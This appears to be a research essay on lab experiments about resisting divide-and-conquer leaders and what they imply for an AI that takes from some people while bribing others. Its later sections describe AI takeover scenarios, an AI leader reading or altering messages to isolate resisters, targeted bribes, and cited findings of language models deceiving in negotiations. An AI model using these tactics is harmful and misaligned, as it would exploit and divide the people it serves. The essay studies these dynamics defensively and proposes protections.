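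Few of these experiments varied the number of people directly. In the mobbing game, Abbink and Doğan found that mobs with an immune member were no less common in larger groups, even though more people had to agree. Experiments on the prisoner's dilemma have found that cooperation falls as players are added, because each is less sure of the others. Leaders may also become greedier as groups grow. Gordon and Puurtinen cite research in which people behaved more selfishly towards larger groups. In their own experiment, proposers gave away about half the points when resistance was hard or impossible, as people often do with a single responder. Split among three responders, that left each with about 17 points, compared with 25 under an equal division.

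## Do people punish an unfair machine as they punish an unfair person?

In all the resistance games described so far, the leader has been a person whom the responders could blame. Cason and Mui's explanation of resistance depends on that blame, because some beneficiaries in their model give up money when they dislike a leader for profiting from a transgression. If a computer program made the same choice, responders might treat it as bad luck and be less willing to pay to defeat it.

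Even a moderate loss of anger could end resistance. Suppose a quarter of beneficiaries would join a challenge against a person, but only an eighth would join one against a machine. A victim who cares only about money needs a one-in-six chance of being joined to make a challenge worthwhile, so these victims would stop challenging the machine too.

Most of the evidence comes from the ultimatum game, in which a responder can refuse an unfair split by giving up her own share. Researchers have long compared proposals from people with those from computers, and more recently with those from language models. The results seem to depend on who receives the machine's share, which may go to nobody or to a person the machine decides for. Participants might also think the machine wants the money for its own purposes.

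### Offers from computers

In an early study, *When social outcomes aren't fair* (Blount, 1995), a computer picked the split at random. People accepted unequal splits more often from the computer than from another participant.

Sanfey et al. (2003), in *The Neural Basis of Economic Decision-Making in the Ultimatum Game*, scanned the brains of 19 people as they responded to proposals for dividing $10. Each person met ten supposed partners beforehand, then received ten offers from them and ten from a computer. The experimenters had scripted the two sets to be identical. Half the offers in each were even splits, and the rest gave the responder $3, $2 or $1.

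Everyone accepted the even splits. When a person seemed to be making the offer, responders refused $2 47 percent of the time and $1 61 percent of the time. The article shows the rates for the computer only in a chart, but its test statistics imply that responders refused 16 percent of the computer's $2 offers and 34 percent of its $1 offers. The gap is large, but the sample is small, and the tests treat each decision as independent even though every participant made two at each amount.

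The scans also showed more activity in the anterior insula when unfair offers came from people than when the same offers came from a computer, and participants with more activity there refused more unfair offers. Sanfey et al. read this as a sign of anger or disgust. The same region is also active in pain and hunger, so the scans alone can't establish which feeling it was.

A later brain-imaging experiment, *Money talks*, found a similar gap among 28 people who received offers of 50 or 20 percent. They refused 34 percent of offers from people and 18 percent of offers from computers, across both offer sizes. They refused 56 percent of unfair offers when the sum was small and 38 percent when it was large.

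### Is it the choice or the money?

When an unfair offer comes from a computer rather than a person, nobody chose to be unfair, and refusing may punish nobody. Some experiments have varied one of these factors while holding the other constant.

In *There's Something about a Fair Split*, 50 participants accepted or refused 8:2 splits. Sometimes the proposer chose the split, and sometimes a computer chose it for the proposer. Participants refused 33.2 percent of the proposers' splits and 30.5 percent of the computer's. The difference was statistically significant but much smaller than the gaps in the two brain-imaging studies.

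The proposer's alternatives made much more difference. Participants refused the 8:2 split 47.3 percent of the time when the proposer could have offered an even split, and 22.3 percent of the time when there was no alternative. The leader in Cason and Mui's game can always leave both responders alone, so he resembles a proposer who turned down the even split. People may think a program simply carries out its instructions and has no alternative. If so, they may judge it as participants judged the proposer who had only one possible offer, no matter who receives the money.

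Other researchers have used the impunity game, in which a responder who refuses an offer gives up her own share but the proposer keeps his. *Social preferences trump emotions in human responses to unfair offers* reports that participants refused 33.3 percent of unfair offers in an ultimatum game and only 6.5 percent in an impunity game. The proposers didn't know which game they were playing, so the offers were equally unfair in both. Anger seems to lead people to refuse mainly when the proposer will lose something too, although other experimenters have recorded refusal rates of about 40 percent in the impunity game.

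When a computer keeps none of the money, refusing its offer costs the responder money and punishes nobody, as in the impunity game. This could explain much of people's leniency towards computers.

### When the machine's earnings go to nobody

Experimenters don't always make clear what happens to a computer's share. Sanfey et al. don't mention in their main text who received it. The researchers who collected the brain scans described in *Social reward and nonsocial reward processing across the adult lifespan* told participants that an algorithm had chosen the computer's offers and that its winnings would return to the laboratory's funds.

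These games don't show that people would let such a machine exploit someone else. Refusing a computer's offer in a two-player ultimatum game helps nobody, whereas a beneficiary who joins a successful challenge in the resistance game raises the victim's payoff from 2 to 7. Removing the person who profits also changes what several theories in the third section imply.

Suppose the leader is a machine whose francs go back to the laboratory, so the beneficiary ignores them and compares her payoff only with the victim's. If both acquiesce, she gets 9 and the victim gets 2, and if both challenge, they get 7 each. Under Fehr and Schmidt's model, acquiescing is worth 9 − 7β to her and joint resistance is worth 7, so she prefers joint resistance if β is above about 0.29. The table compares these results with those for a human leader.

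| What the beneficiary values | Leader is a person | Leader is a machine whose earnings go to nobody |
|---|---|---|
| Only her own payoff | Never prefers resistance | Never prefers resistance |
| Her own payoff and equal payoffs | Prefers it if β is above 4 (the model requires less than 1) | Prefers it if β is above 0.29 |
| The total payoff | Never (14 against 19) | Always (14 against 11) |
| The lowest payoff | Never (0 against 2) | Always (7 against 2) |
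| Her own payoff and the victim's | Prefers it if w is above 0.4 | Prefers it if w is above 0.4 |
| Her own payoff and the leader's loss | Prefers it if *a* is above 0.25 | Never, unless the machine itself angers her |

Concern for equality, for the total payoff or for the worst-off player can each give people a reason to resist a machine, because its losses hurt nobody, but none of these concerns is a reason to resist a person. Sympathy for the victim has the same effect in both cases, and only anger at the leader is weaker when the leader is a machine.

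An experimenter could compare human and machine leaders to find out why beneficiaries resist. Anger at a person would be an unlikely explanation if beneficiaries challenged both kinds of leader equally often, but the most likely one if they stopped challenging when the leader was a machine.

### When a language model decides for a person

Most people who negotiate with an AI will face one that acts for somebody, such as a landlord or an employer. Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025) studied this situation in *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, using an online experiment with 2,905 participants who were fairly representative of the United Kingdom in age, gender and education.

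Participants played five two-player games. In each, an early 2023 version of ChatGPT could decide for one of the players. In some treatments it did so with a probability of one half, and in others the player chose whether to delegate. Either way, that player was a real participant who received the resulting payoff. In the treatments that disclosed the use of AI, the other player made two decisions, one in case the first player had decided in person and one in case ChatGPT had. The table shows the averages for those treatments.

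| Decision | Partner decided | ChatGPT decided for the partner |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the partner with money | 74% | 62% |
| Returned to a partner who had trusted them (out of 6) | 2.55 | 2.35 |
| Cooperated in a prisoner's dilemma | 56% | 49% |
| Cooperated in a stag hunt | 76% | 70% |
| Made the most common choice in a matching game | 69% | 60% |
| Offered as proposer in the ultimatum game (out of 10) | 4.81 | 4.53 |
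| Smallest offer they would accept (out of 10) | 4.12 | 4.17 |

The last row is the direct measure of punishment. Participants demanded slightly more when ChatGPT had made the offer, the opposite of what the older experiments found. But the difference is only about 3 percent of the standard deviation, the same as if one participant in twenty had raised her minimum by 1 and the rest had not changed theirs. People therefore punished ChatGPT's offers about as much as a person's.

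That is what one would expect if participants cared mainly about who got the money, since refusing ChatGPT's offer cost a real person his share. The gap may also have been narrower because participants stated a minimum in advance. Unlike participants in the brain scanners, they never reacted to an actual insulting offer, so anger may have influenced them less.

In the other rows, people treated a partner worse when ChatGPT decided for him, giving him less and trusting him less, although he would bear the consequences. Dvorak and colleagues summarised each participant's decisions in an index of how much they contributed to payoffs. This index was 0.04 lower towards ChatGPT than towards a person when the takeover was random, and 0.08 lower when the partner had a choice about delegating. Part of the larger gap may reflect goodwill towards partners who chose to decide for themselves. In a separate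 test, participants were about equally prosocial towards ChatGPT whether or not the partner had chosen to use it.

Some of the caution was a mistake. In the stag hunt, cooperating earns more on average if the partner is more than 50 percent likely to cooperate. ChatGPT always cooperated, yet 30 percent of participants did not cooperate with it. If a responder in the resistance game let an AI decide for her, the other responder might doubt her for the same reason, even if the AI were certain to challenge.

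These reactions also depended on knowing that ChatGPT was involved. When participants couldn't tell whether the partner or ChatGPT had made a decision, they behaved as they did towards a person. A separate group of 647 people saw pairs of decisions, one made by a human and one by ChatGPT, and tried to pick out ChatGPT's. They did no better than guessing, except in the prisoner's dilemma.

### Harsher judgments, but not always harsher punishment

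Recent studies disagree on whether people punish machines and people equally. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026) report in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* that a 2025 study by Borthakur, Diep and Plaks found participants were more likely to refuse low offers from an AI than from a person, and less likely to refuse high ones. Participants also reported more negative emotions after unfair offers from the AI. The game was repeated, which may matter because a responder can refuse one offer to get a better one next time. If participants thought an AI would adjust more readily than a person, they had a selfish reason to refuse its low offers more often.

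Niszczota and Antoniou studied what people consider acceptable rather than what they do. Some participants read that someone had handed a decision to a language model, others read about a person deciding for himself, and the researchers compared the two groups' ratings. To discourage participants from merely stating their own opinions, they paid a bonus for matching the most common answer in the same group. The ratings therefore measure what people think others will find appropriate.

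In the first experiment, 1,153 people in Britain rated the appropriateness of all 11 possible splits of £10 between a person and a recipient who could not refuse. One group rated splits made by a person, and the other rated the same splits made by a language model acting for a person. Both groups considered an even split the most appropriate. But participants rated eight of the splits as less appropriate when the model had made them, including every split that favoured the person it acted for. On a scale from −1 to 1, the largest difference was 0.21, for giving away £4.

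The second experiment asked 1,505 people in the United States how appropriate it was to refuse offers in an ultimatum game. When the offer was below half, they considered refusing equally appropriate whether a language model or a person had made it. The abstract says that people consider it more appropriate to reject machines' offers, but that difference appears only for offers above half. For example, participants found it more appropriate to refuse £8 out of £10 from a language model than from a person. Niszczota and Antoniou suggest that people consider such an offer unfair to the person the model represents.

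People disapproved more of a stingy machine than of a stingy person, but did not think it deserved more punishment. One explanation is that refusing the offer hurts the person behind the machine, who didn't choose it. In the resistance game, the same reasoning might protect a leader who delegated his choice to an AI. Responders could strongly condemn the transgression and still be no more willing to pay to defeat it.

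Raters also considered it equally appropriate for a language model or a person to refuse an offer on someone's behalf, which suggests that people accept machines as enforcers. That would matter to responders who wanted an AI to challenge the leader for them.

### A machine with aims of its own

Participants in these experiments were never told that the machine wanted anything for itself. Niszczota and Antoniou mention that people might be outraged if they thought a language model was working on its "own" behalf, but they consider it more plausible that people would see the model as acting for a person. Their participants, and those in the experiment by Dvorak and colleagues, knew that the machine was acting for a person.

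People may not see a language model as purely its user's instrument. Dvorak and colleagues let some participants personalise ChatGPT by answering seven questions, such as whether they preferred fairness or efficiency, and their partners knew this. If people had been wary only because they didn't know whose wishes ChatGPT was carrying out, personalising it should have helped, but the payoff index was 0.66 with it and 0.65 without. This evidence is weak because participants doubted that seven answers could represent a person.

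Testing a machine with its own aims would be hard for economists, who generally avoid deceiving participants. They could not truthfully say that a program wanted money unless the money did something for it. They could let a program spend its earnings on staying in the game for more rounds, which would give responders something to take away from it. But the program's gains might not anger responders enough for them to pay to do this.

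### Several people facing one machine

In most of these games one person plays against the machine, so its offers cannot favour one player over another. Alexopoulos, Pfabigan and colleagues (2013), in *Agency matters! Social preferences in the three-person ultimatum game*, tested an offer closer to divide-and-conquer. They paired 36 students at the University of Vienna who did not know each other, and let each pair meet before the experiment. One student in each pair, the responder, could accept or refuse proposals for dividing 12, 15 or 18 euros among the proposer and the two students. The other student had no say. If the responder refused, nobody got anything.

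People had made half of the 324 proposals earlier, and a computer generated the rest. A share counted as fair if it was a third of the total and unfair if it was less than 15 percent. The table shows how often the median responder accepted each kind of offer.

| Shares for the two students | Offer from a person | Offer from a computer |
|---|---|---|
| Fair to both | 100% | 100% |
| Unfair to both | 0% | 2% |
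| Unfair to the responder only | 33% | 29% |
| Unfair to the powerless student only | 52% | 67% |

Overall, responders accepted 52 percent of offers from people and 53 percent from the computer. Unlike responders in the older two-player experiments, they were not more lenient towards the computer when they got an unfair share themselves. They may have been more lenient when only the other student did, which is the situation most like a beneficiary's. The median responder then accepted 67 percent of the computer's offers, 15 percentage points more than for people. But this result comes from 18 responders whose choices varied widely, and Alexopoulos and colleagues did not test that difference separately.

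Refusing was also cheap. Each student was paid for only four randomly chosen proposals, so giving up a 5-euro share cost the responder about 6 cents on average. That may help explain why responders refused so many offers that were unfair only to the other student, whereas Güth and van Damme found no clear case of this. Responders had also just met the other student, which may have made a difference.

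The responder in Vienna could block an offer on her own, so the experiment doesn't test whether two people would act together against a machine. The computer also didn't give her extra money for accepting the other student's loss. In Landeo and Spier's contract experiment, where two buyers had to act together, those who could communicate signed less readily when the seller was a computer than when it was a person.

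Both experiments are relevant to a machine that takes from one person and pays another. The Vienna figures suggest that people may be less angry about the mistreatment of someone else when a computer is responsible. The contract experiment suggests that they may also be less grateful for a computer's payment. If a beneficiary felt less of both, she could be easier or harder for a machine to win over than for a human leader, depending on which feeling had mattered more to her.

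## What do the experiments imply for people facing an AI that makes selective offers?

An AI system that ran a workplace, a housing company or a public budget could, like the leader in Cason and Mui's game, take from some people and give others a reason not to object. No published experiment seems to have let an AI choose whom to take from and whom to pay while two people decided whether to stop it. The inferences below are extrapolations from experiments with human leaders, and the experimenters did not make them.

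The closest earlier work is a theoretical model in Park and Tegmark's *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment* (2023). It describes a conflict between a movement that wants AI to assist workers and one that wants AI to replace them. Each side can be united or split into parts, and they fight a series of battles until one has lost all its ground. If the replacement side is twice as strong overall and has two parts, the model gives a united opposition a 33 percent chance of winning, an opposition split in two a 20 percent chance, and one split in four a 6 percent chance.

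Uniting requires each member to give up something now, and any member can block it. People refuse if they care little about the future, underestimate the harm, or think the fight is already lost or won. Some refuse because they expect to gain if the other side wins, though Park and Tegmark say this belief may be mistaken. In the resistance game the belief is correct, because the beneficiary earns more if the leader succeeds. Warning people about a common danger can unite those who have misjudged their interests, but it gives a selfish beneficiary no reason to resist.

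In that theory, AI companies do the dividing, mainly by influencing what people believe. Others have described AI systems that win human allies for themselves. Kokotajlo (2020) cited the conquistadors as a precedent for an AI takeover. The Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque usually had about a thousand European soldiers and faced larger armies, but he won local allies by exploiting conflicts between his opponents. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) considers how an AI inside the company that develops it might bribe employees with promises of future reward. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) argues that AI agents could soon hire people with particular skills to carry out parts of a crime.

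These are scenarios rather than experimental results. Most of them involve people who actively help, whereas a beneficiary in the laboratory only has to do nothing. An AI that only needed people to stay out of the way would be asking much less of them than one that needed accomplices.

An AI might also make a leader's allies unnecessary. *AI-Enabled Coups*, by the research organisation Forethought, warns that leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to them. In the experiments, the leader loses everything if both responders challenge, so the results apply only while people can still defeat a leader by acting together.

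### If the leader can read the messages

Responders resisted most when they could talk freely. The leader took no part in their conversation, but an AI that ran the company's e-mail or the tenants' chat group could read what they wrote. In Cason and Mui's 2007 experiment, leaders who could see the simple messages used them to choose whom to take from, so this access would probably weaken resistance. It might also stop some conversations from starting. Ronay and colleagues found that gossip and low trust partly explained why followers united against domineering leaders, and people presumably gossip less when they think the leader is listening.

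A leader who could alter messages would have a bigger advantage, because responders almost never resisted together after the beneficiary signalled that she would acquiesce. The leader could make every victim believe that she had no partner by changing each beneficiary's promise to resist into a refusal. He would need to change only about a third of the beneficiaries' messages, because the rest were already refusals.

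*Be Careful Who You Trust* (2026) describes a way to study this kind of tampering, using language models as players. In a stag hunt, each player reports its intended action, its confidence and a one-sentence reason. A program corrupts some of these reports, and the players do not know how many. Experimenters could corrupt messages between two human responders in the same way, provided they warned the responders beforehand that this might happen.

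Responders also resisted more when the leader could not tell which of them had challenged him. An AI with records of everyone's habits might work it out. If a leader keeps transgressing and identifies and targets a past resister with probability q, she earns 2 francs with probability q and 9 otherwise, an average of 9 − 7q. A leader who guesses is right half the time, so she averages 5.5 francs. If he is right 80 percent of the time, she averages 3.4. That difference of 2.1 francs in each later round is more than the 2 francs she gave up by resisting.

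Some human leaders probably held back because they had met resistance early and overestimated how common it was, which protected responders. A system that pooled the results of thousands of encounters would have a more accurate estimate. If it cared only about its earnings, it would hold back only where resistance was common enough to make transgression unprofitable.

### If the leader can set the bribe

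Cason and Mui fixed the bribe at 1 franc, but the leader has 3 francs to divide after a divide-and-conquer transgression, so he could offer the beneficiary up to 3. The table shows how the thresholds from earlier sections change as the bribe grows. The fourth column shows how much a beneficiary must dislike each franc the leader earns, measured in francs of her own, before she prefers joint resistance.

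| Bribe | Beneficiary's payoff | Leader's payoff | Dislike needed to resist | Joint resistance at which the leader should stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 9 | 0.11 | 33% |
| 1 | 9 | 8 | 0.25 | 25% |
| 2 | 10 | 7 | 0.43 | 14% |
| 2.5 | 10.5 | 6.5 | 0.54 | 8% |

If a leader can't tell responders apart, a bigger bribe wins over more of them but leaves him less profit if he isn't defeated. A leader who knows how much each person dislikes him can pay each just enough to accept. For example, someone whose dislike is 0.4 would reject the standard bribe and join a victim who was sure to challenge, but she would accept about 1.9 francs, and the leader would still earn 7.1. He could profitably buy off anyone whose dislike was below 0.67. An AI that had talked to people for months might estimate these differences much better than a student playing with anonymous strangers in the lab.

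Human sellers in the exclusive-contract experiments gained less from setting their own payments than theory predicts. *Strategic Complexity Promotes Egalitarianism in Legislative Bargaining* (2025) suggests one reason. Negotiators who are unsure of their own or other people's reasoning may hedge by making generous offers, even ones that benefit everyone. An AI that was better at this reasoning would have less need to hedge.

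The bribe must also be believable. In the laboratory the software pays the beneficiary automatically, but a promise from an AI may be harder to rely on. The Transformer article *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* points out that a deal with one instance of a chatbot may not bind the others. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* argues that commitment problems, where one side can't credibly promise to keep an agreement, are especially likely in a conflict between AI and humanity.

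This doubt hardly matters in a single encounter, because a selfish beneficiary earns more by staying out even if the bribe never arrives. It matters much more in repeated dealings, where she gains from acquiescing mostly by remaining the beneficiary. If she thinks the AI will turn on her later, she has a selfish reason to help the victim now.

### If the leader can talk

Leaders in the resistance game never spoke to the responders, so the game offers no evidence of what a persuasive leader could achieve. The best evidence on persuasion by AI comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). They ran four experiments in which 6,923 people held text conversations with AI systems or human persuaders, without being told which. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal on a 100-point scale before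 and after the conversation.

AI systems moved opinion 8.2 points more than ordinary participants did, 5.6 more than the winners of a persuasion tournament, and 4.6 more than elite debaters, who had prepared and could win cash prizes. Coaching the debaters with transcripts and the AI itself narrowed the gap, but it closed only when the AI had to write messages as short and as slowly as the debaters did. The AI then did no better than the coached debaters.

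Speed seems to matter because it lets the AI make more claims. An unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, while the slowed version made about 12. Making more claims predicted more persuasion, whether or not the claims were accurate. Participants could hardly tell when a partner was making things up.

In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional fundraisers raised the average gift by about 7 pence compared with a neutral conversation, and the AI raised it by about 21 pence. These sums are close to what a beneficiary gives up by resisting, roughly 20 US cents. An AI working for the victim might therefore persuade beneficiaries to give up that much, but an AI leader would have an easier task, because it would only have to persuade them to keep the money.

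When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect on donations had disappeared after about four and a half months. This fading does little to protect a responder who must decide at once, but it would matter if she could reconsider later. The researchers also note that the money at stake was small and that the persuaders were strangers. A victim who is also a friend may be more convincing.

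A persuasive leader could also tell each responder something different. *Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested language models in a four-player conquest game with private, non-binding deals. Judging by their recorded reasoning, the models sent a deceptive message in 20 percent of negotiations, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the strongest, did so in 31 percent. Prompting the models to deceive when necessary raised their win rate from 22 to 33 percent, though prompts to bargain harder or to seek more support helped almost as much. Restricting a model to one negotiating partner lowered its win rate to 17 percent, so part of its success came from dealing with several opponents.

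Humans won 41.5 percent of the 82 games in which one person played against three AI opponents, about as often as Gemini 3.1 Pro won from the same starting positions. The humans rarely promised to support an opponent, while the AI players promised support about six times as often per deal. But the three AI players were competing with one another, so the result doesn't show how people would do against a single AI that held all the private conversations at once.

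### Would people side with one another against an AI?

An AI that takes from people might unite them by giving them a common opponent. *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026) reports the most directly relevant experiment, which put 2,234 Americans into groups of three to divide 12 points and labelled some players "AI". Any two players could agree on a division without the third, who then earned nothing in that round. People made every decision, so the experiment measured only reactions to the label.

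In mixed groups, players labelled AI earned about 18 percent less than those labelled human. The gap was about the same whether the instructions described the AI as independent or as acting for a person. When human-labelled players faced one opponent of each kind, 1,115 of the 1,774 two-player agreements they joined were with the other human-labelled player.

That figure overstates solidarity because it counts every pair of humans twice, once for each member. Counting each agreement once gives roughly 560 between the two humans and 660 between one human and the supposed AI. So in more than half of these agreements, someone joined the "AI" and left the other human with nothing. Random pairing would have produced that result two-thirds of the time. People also kept about the same number of points whichever partner they had, so they did not clearly demand more for dealing with an AI. They did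 prefer humans, but only slightly, and an AI with a good offer could probably overcome that preference. However, these "AI" players had taken nothing from anyone beforehand, and people might react more strongly to a machine that had just robbed someone.

Experiments with actual language models provide less evidence about people. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) had 216 people and a set of language models play the same three-player trading game, but no person played against a model. According to *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* (2026), there is almost no research on how language models form groups.

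*Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (Ali, 2026) shows models making selective offers. Copies of one model represented three groups, and each copy was told to get the best payoff for its own group. In 12 games with GPT-4.1, played under two message conditions, 15 of 24 offers passed under majority voting, and all 15 left one group worse off. When all three groups had to agree, only two offers passed, and both helped every group.

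### Losses, numbers and stakes

Successful resistance in the laboratory gives the victim back everything she lost. Some losses to an AI might be permanent, such as a career that it has automated or control that people have handed over. If resistance recovered only half of the victim's 6 francs, she would need a one in three chance of help to justify challenging, up from one in six. If it recovered less than a sixth, she would lose money by challenging even if she were certain to get help. A beneficiary who cares about the victim would also have less reason to help, since the sacrifice would achieve less. Experimenters have not varied recovery in this game, but reducing it would probably reduce resistance. People who expect losses to become permanent have a reason to resist early, while they can still prevent them.

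An AI might also deal with thousands of people instead of two. Larger numbers would help it if everyone had to join the resistance, but hurt it if a modest fraction were enough, because it would then have to make attractive offers to many people. People in large groups also find it harder to learn who else has received an offer, which would help an AI that talks to them one at a time.

Cason and Mui recruited students, who played for small sums. In the two-type model, multiplying every payoff by a thousand changes nothing, because a beneficiary compares her loss with the leader's. Real people may weigh those losses differently when more money is involved. In one of the ultimatum experiments in the previous section, people refused fewer unfair offers when the sum was larger, so beneficiaries would probably resist less if the bribe were a month's wages. Victims, however, might try harder because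 they would have more to recover. Employees or citizens may also behave differently from students. They often know one another and will meet again, and friends in the Amsterdam experiment resisted more than strangers.

### What would protect responders?

The laboratory results support letting people communicate through a channel that the AI can neither read nor alter. They also support hiding the names of people who refuse a favour, or forbidding the AI to give them worse terms afterwards. Hiding names works badly in small groups, where guessing who refused is nearly as useful as having a record, so a rule against retaliation might matter more there. A company deploying the AI could enforce this rule by having someone outside the system check the terms offered to people who refused.

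Requiring both responders' consent to a transgression would go further, because the victim could block it alone and the bribe would be useless. In Ali's second set of games, which used another model and required all three representatives to agree, the voters approved all 37 offers that helped everyone and blocked all 83 that hurt one group, but this left 83 of 120 negotiations without a deal. Telling the proposer how many groups would gain from each plan raised the number of agreements from 6 to 31 out of 60.

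Responders could also outbid the leader if they had a reliable way to pay each other, such as software that holds the victim's payment and releases it only after both have challenged. Joint resistance gains the victim 5 francs. Even if the leader spent his entire profit on the bribe, the beneficiary would lose only 4 by joining the victim, who could compensate her and still gain. The victim can outbid the leader because the transgression destroys half of what he takes. If nothing were lost, he would have 6 francs to divide and could offer a bribe of more than 4, which the victim could not match.

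AI tools could help people find others with similar offers, translate between them or draft an agreement. *Choose Your Agent* (2026) compares three uses of AI in three-player trading, where it advises a player, comments on the player's own ideas or negotiates in the player's place. A tool could also challenge on a person's behalf only if the other responder's tool did the same. That would spare victims the loss from challenging alone, but it would not compensate the beneficiary for her lost share. Hackenburg and colleagues also warn that the companies supplying persuasive AI could decide which positions it will argue for. A tenant, for example, might be asking for advice from the same system that set her rent.

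Limiting how fast and how much the AI leader can write would remove its measured advantage over expert persuaders, but it would still be as persuasive as a coached debater. A waiting period before people accept an offer might also help, but Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with participants only after several months, so their results don't show how much the AI's effect fades within a day or a week.

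### An experiment that would answer the question

A direct test could keep Cason and Mui's payoffs and free conversation but have a language model play the leader. The model would be told to earn as much as possible for a real participant who receives its payoff, so that responders who defeat it cost somebody money, as they do when the leader is human. Groups would stay together for eight rounds, because reading messages helps a leader only if it can act on them later.

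The experimenters would vary whether the model could read the responders' conversation and whether it could write privately to each of them, which makes four conditions. In a fifth, a person would lead without either ability. Comparing the fifth condition with the one in which the model had neither ability would show how much the results depend on the leader being a machine. Comparisons among the four model conditions would show how much they depend on what the model can do.

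If the responders jointly resisted the first transgression 58 percent of the time without these abilities, the study would need about 120 groups in each condition to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall to 40 percent. The four machine conditions would require 960 responders and 480 people to receive the model's earnings, and the fifth would require another 360 people. The total of 1,800 participants is twice as many as Cason and colleagues plan to recruit for their study of political disagreement. If one recipient collected the earnings of several groups, the study would need considerably fewer people. A follow-up could let the leader choose a bribe between 0 and 3 francs, and a smaller sample could play for ten times the money.
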